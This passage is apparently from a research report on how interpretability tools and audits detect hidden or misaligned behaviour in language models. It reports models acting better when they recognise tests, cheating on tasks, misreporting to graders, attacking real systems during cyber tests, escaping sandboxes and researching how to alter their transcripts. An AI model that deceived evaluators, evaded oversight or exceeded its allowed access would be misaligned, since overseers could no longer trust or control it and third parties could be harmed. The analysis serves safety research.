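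The main objection to all these results is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. The researchers planted each behaviour by briefly training a finished model on a single theme. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that such narrow training leaves readable traces in the activations. An agent that compared activations from before and after the training could identify the theme much more accurately than one that only used prompts. A behaviour that emerged gradually, from training on millions of varied tasks, might leave more diffuse traces.

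*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* strengthens the objection. One of the two new methods it tests on AuditBench subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change. That isolates the planted behaviour, so the change must be highly concentrated. Some of the concentration comes from the way AuditBench planted the behaviours, using a small add-on that could change each table of weights in at most 64 independent directions out of thousands, but one direction is still far fewer than 64. A developer auditing a new model could subtract an earlier version's weights in the same way, but ordinary training would have changed many other things in between.

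Making the targets harder is a partial answer. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of AuditBench model and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stricter training. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark of only the easiest type would have made interpretability look much better, and nobody knows which type is closest to a naturally occurring fault. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on many types.

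A tool's failure to find a planted behaviour is probably more informative than its success. If it can't find a concentrated change on one theme, there is little reason to expect it to find a diffuse one. But these models were trained to conceal their behaviour, and a naturally flawed model might not be, so its fault could be easier to bring out in conversation even if it is more diffuse inside the model.

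A more realistic trial would test whether auditors can find faults that developers discovered in ordinary models only after release. There would be few cases, and the auditors, whether people or models, must not have seen news reports of the faults.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit can also fail because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The model may mention it in its reasoning, or signs of it may appear only in the activations.

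Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour in several ways. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for obscure facts, recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. In safety tests, the worry is that a model will look better than it is because it recognises the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

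In the system card (the report that a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld full results from scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The company did not trust the results to represent real situations. Simon Willison's blog quotes its explanation. The model often wrote that it was being tested, and the scenarios were variants of only three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model recognised them as tests even when it didn't say so.

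There was some evidence that Sonnet 4.5's good results were not mainly due to the model recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, pointed out that it also improved in tests that could easily have been real use. Single requests for harmful help are perhaps an example, since real users send these too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 answered 99.29 percent of them harmlessly, compared with 98.22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, which cuts the failures by more than half. But a model that behaves well on short requests may still behave badly in a long task that gives it real power, which is where tests are easiest to recognise.

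### Suppressing the signs of recognition

Anthropic's more direct approach was to weaken the recognition inside the model and run the tests again. The technique is called activation steering. To find a direction for it, researchers can run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and average the difference between the two sets of activations. Hua, who works on the same problem, reports that Anthropic used pairs that described a scenario as fictional or real, as well as features from sparse autoencoders. While the model works, the researchers subtract the direction from its activations:

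h′ = h − αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction and α sets the strength. In a made-up example with two activations, h is (5, 2), v is (2, 0) and α is 1.5, so h′ = h − αv = (2, 2). A larger α removes more of the signal, but also more of anything else that v represents.

Two of the features in Sonnet 4.5 that grew stronger during training represented "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic suppressed such features, the model wrote much less often that it was being tested and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

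Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, and the effect varied:

- For Claude Opus 4.6, the company found "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.
- For Claude Mythos Preview, suppression made the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. This comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card.
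- For Claude Opus 4.7, deception reportedly rose more sharply than in any earlier model.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, and that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The company judged that the effects on behaviour were modest so far.

A model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable sign that it has recognised a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

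For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reports a measure based on the model's internals. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the company's automated audits, and another model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator's readings connect recognition of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The results are in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

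| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair. A model might refuse a harmful request partly because it looks like a test, and still have refused the same request from a real user. To find out how often that happens, Anthropic would have to publish rates of misbehaviour on the same scenarios with and without the recognition.

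### What suppression can show about real use

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of ordinary test runs and in 8 percent of runs where researchers suppress its recognition of tests. There are at least three possible explanations for the difference. The most obvious is that the model behaved better in the ordinary runs because it recognised the test.

Any large disturbance to the activations might make a model behave worse, so researchers can subtract a random direction of the same size as a check. If misbehaviour then rises to 7 percent, recognition explains little of the change. If it stays at 2 percent, the effect is specific to the direction they chose.

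Even then, the direction may represent more than recognition of tests. A feature for fake or suspicious content would also help the model when a real fraudster writes to it. Suppressing that feature could make the model more gullible, and so more willing to help with misuse, without revealing how it behaves when nobody is testing it. This might explain some of the result on Mythos Preview. Using a random direction as a control would not expose the problem, because suppressing a random direction doesn't make the model gullible.

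Researchers can check the method itself on planted behaviours. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda trained a model to add type hints, which are notes on the kind of data a variable holds, to its Python code in tests but not in ordinary use. When they subtracted a direction for test recognition, the model wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had taken the direction from the model before they planted the behaviour, so they weren't simply reversing their own training. This is good evidence that suppressing test recognition can uncover a difference in conduct, though natural differences may not work the same way.

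A rise in misbehaviour under suppression is therefore a useful warning that can show a developer which scenarios to examine, but it can't show how often the model misbehaves in use. The 8 percent in the example comes from an altered model in an invented scenario. To estimate the rate in use, the developer would need to know how often such scenarios occur and how the unaltered model behaves in them.

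The absence of a rise is weaker evidence if the suppression was incomplete, which it may have been. A model can stop writing about tests while its other activations still differ between tests and real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Comparing tests with real use

In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) matched agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in production. They looked at how the agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles on long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas a model that behaves well only when watched would be expected to do better in them.

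The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the test's purpose. To see whether such ideas affect conduct, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, and a false purpose shifted them in the opposite direction from the correct one.

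This complicates the suppression experiments, because suppressing a direction computed from test and non-test prompts may remove the model's general representation of a test but leave its representation of what the test measures, which had the larger effect in OpenAI's study. Direct comparison works only for situations that are common in production.

Other models do respond to being told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34 to 7 percent. A developer who tested only with that line would have underestimated cheating without it almost fivefold. Cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days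 and used a single task, and its author calls it very tentative, but it suggests that results about one model may not apply to its immediate successor.

A model that mistakenly believes it is being tested can also be dangerous. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In one case, it attempted a software supply-chain attack on people who had nothing to do with the test.

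Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The belief that everything was simulated may therefore have caused the attacks in some runs and been an excuse for them in others. Suppressing that belief inside the model could help to distinguish these cases, since a model that still attacks was probably not relying on it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to count harmful actions in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

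## How developers and reviewers weigh interpretability evidence

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain neural networks completely by splitting them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. Circuit tracing came out of that effort. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

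Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial explanations has grown. Developers monitor models mostly by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

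The team has had more success translating activations into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

### A forecast for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, 2025). Lindsey's update suggests that Anthropic has not reached this goal. The tools detect some problems, but not reliably. If "by 2027" means the end of that year, the company has about twelve months left.

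The Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, cites the same essay for a longer estimate of 5 to 10 years to reliably understand models' internals. That would be between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to judge the estimate.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues in December 2025, explained that Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks safety problems that suit its skills and measures progress on tasks where it can see whether a method worked. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising when it is being tested.

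Some researchers still pursue full explanation. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) disputes the common belief that single neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. That belief is the main reason researchers train substitutes such as transcoders. In an old image model, researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this view a working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, researchers could study the network directly, but they would still have to show that readable neurons let them predict what it does.

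### Translating activations into text

Anthropic described its translation method in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives the activations for a single token, taken about two thirds of the way through the model, and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other reads only that text and tries to rebuild the original activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which they measure as

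fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

The trained pairs score 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where a pair that always predicts the average activations scores 0 and a perfect pair scores 1.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising drift. To check for a private code between the copies, they tried paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. Both changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

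Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. For several behaviours of Opus 4.6, they could check the text against other evidence:

| Behaviour | What the text suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | The model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian | The training data contained translated prompts paired with untranslated answers |
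| A rigged tool returned 492 for a sum, and the model reported the correct 491 without mentioning the conflict | It had already worked out 491 and relied on that | An attribution graph showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's |
| Asked for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, it gave an even one | The model represented even numbers as rewarded | Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text, and shifting the activations to match, made odd answers much more common |

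The first case is probably the most useful to a developer, because it revealed a correctable fault in the training data. In the audit of Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The text described this line as a way to mislead a grader, something the model had not written down.

The text also contains many false statements, and further training did not reduce their rate. The text for a passage about Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. But they could check only claims about the input, so these patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

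The researchers therefore tested indirectly how well the method detects that a model has recognised a test. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the method's text for any of them referred to a test. The share of aware transcripts was higher in tests than in real use, and it fell when the researchers made a test more realistic. Among ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. That rate is low for a rule that a single token can trigger. If each token's text had a 1 percent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 40 percent of ordinary transcripts would have counted as aware.

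This is good evidence that the readings track test recognition. It doesn't show how often they miss it, and a developer would need to know that before treating a negative reading as proof that a model did not recognise a test.

### Incidents that people found by reading transcripts

Interpretability played little part in uncovering the most serious incidents of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environments and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked from the agents' written reasoning, a message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The investigators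 also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI said the model was no longer available even to its own researchers.

The incident supports monitoring written reasoning, since OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also shows a weakness of relying on text, because the agents had researched how to fake or delete their own transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

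Anthropic also found its own incidents by searching text. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic identified three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set containing the fourth. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other case as severe.

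Lindsey's team has since put considerable effort into such investigations, which often depend on knowing why a model acted as it did. Reading activations is well suited to answering that question, but someone has to find the incident first.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's most formal use of this evidence is in its August 2026 risk report, which assesses the risk that a misaligned model with access to an organisation's systems could cause catastrophic harm, for example by planting backdoors in code or corrupting the training data of future models. The report covers the period to 15 July and includes Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

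The argument divides the risk into kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented

Interpretability bears mostly on the first factor. Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed. If that is true, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail if this one were false.

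The main support for the claim comes from behavioural tests. As Mowshowitz summarises them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the models did badly at reasoning out of sight, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. But a model that recognised these tests might do badly on purpose. The translated activations can reveal recognition that a model does not mention, which Mowshowitz says gives "some reassurance". Interpretability therefore has a supporting role, as a check on whether the test results reflect the models' actual abilities.

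Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable, even when the output looks harmless. The company adds that understanding a computation this fully might require powerful interpretability tools "that may not currently exist".

Mowshowitz accepts that the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem as easily as it claims. The company did not realise that models in its cybersecurity tests had internet access until the OpenAI incident prompted a review. The earlier models' weakness at unwritten reasoning is also poor evidence about Mythos 5.2, which was released after the period covered and is much better at it.

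### METR's review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

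METR's review was "relatively lightweight" and drew only on the internal version of the report, so it did not independently test the interpretability tools. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can be sound without knowing the model's aims, but it weakens as models improve. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1 percent. If a more capable model has a 20 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 2 percent. To bring it back to 0.1 percent with the same safeguards, the developer would have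 to show that the chance of misalignment was only 1 percent.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Could a clean reading of the activations show that? Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little", in a passage quoted by Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*. The difference comes from the tool's detection rate. Take the 20 percent chance of misalignment again, and a tool that wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models:

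| Share of misaligned models the tool detects | Chance of misalignment after an alarm | Chance after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 19% |
| 60% | 75% | 10% |
| 96% | 83% | 1% |

An alarm from even the weakest tool is worth investigating, and investigators can look for confirmation elsewhere, as Anthropic did in its training data. A clean reading from the same tool barely changes the estimated chance of misalignment. A developer who doesn't know which row applies can't tell whether that chance is 1 percent or 19 percent, and may be falsely reassured.

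Partial tools can still be useful. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model earns a reward by cheating instead of doing the intended task. Goodfire says its probes can detect the cheating in real time. A developer can act on an alarm from these probes without claiming that a model with no alarms is honest. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks the research would be worth the investment if it helped with the systems that come before it.

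### What would count as validation?

Anthropic has set an explicit standard for another kind of safety work. In February 2026, it committed to building an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it compared an automated system with bounties run between April and September, and in October declared that it had met the goal. The company chose this comparison before it had the result, and the system could have fallen short.

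It is unclear whether any developer's safety framework or regulator's code sets a comparable threshold for interpretability. In its December 2026 *Technical primer*, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that many monitoring techniques are new and their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. Researchers and reviewers decide case by case how much weight to give an interpretability reading.

How much validation an interpretability reading needs should depend on its use. If a reading only suggests where to look, it needs little validation, because investigators will check what they find. A monitor that interrupts an agent needs a measured false alarm rate on ordinary work. A claim that a model has no dangerous aims needs a detection rate measured on models that do have them. To support the 96 percent detection rate in the table at 95 percent confidence, the tool would have to catch about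 75 confirmed cases without missing one. Researchers could plant that many cases, but the result would apply to natural misalignment only if planted cases were no easier to detect than natural ones.
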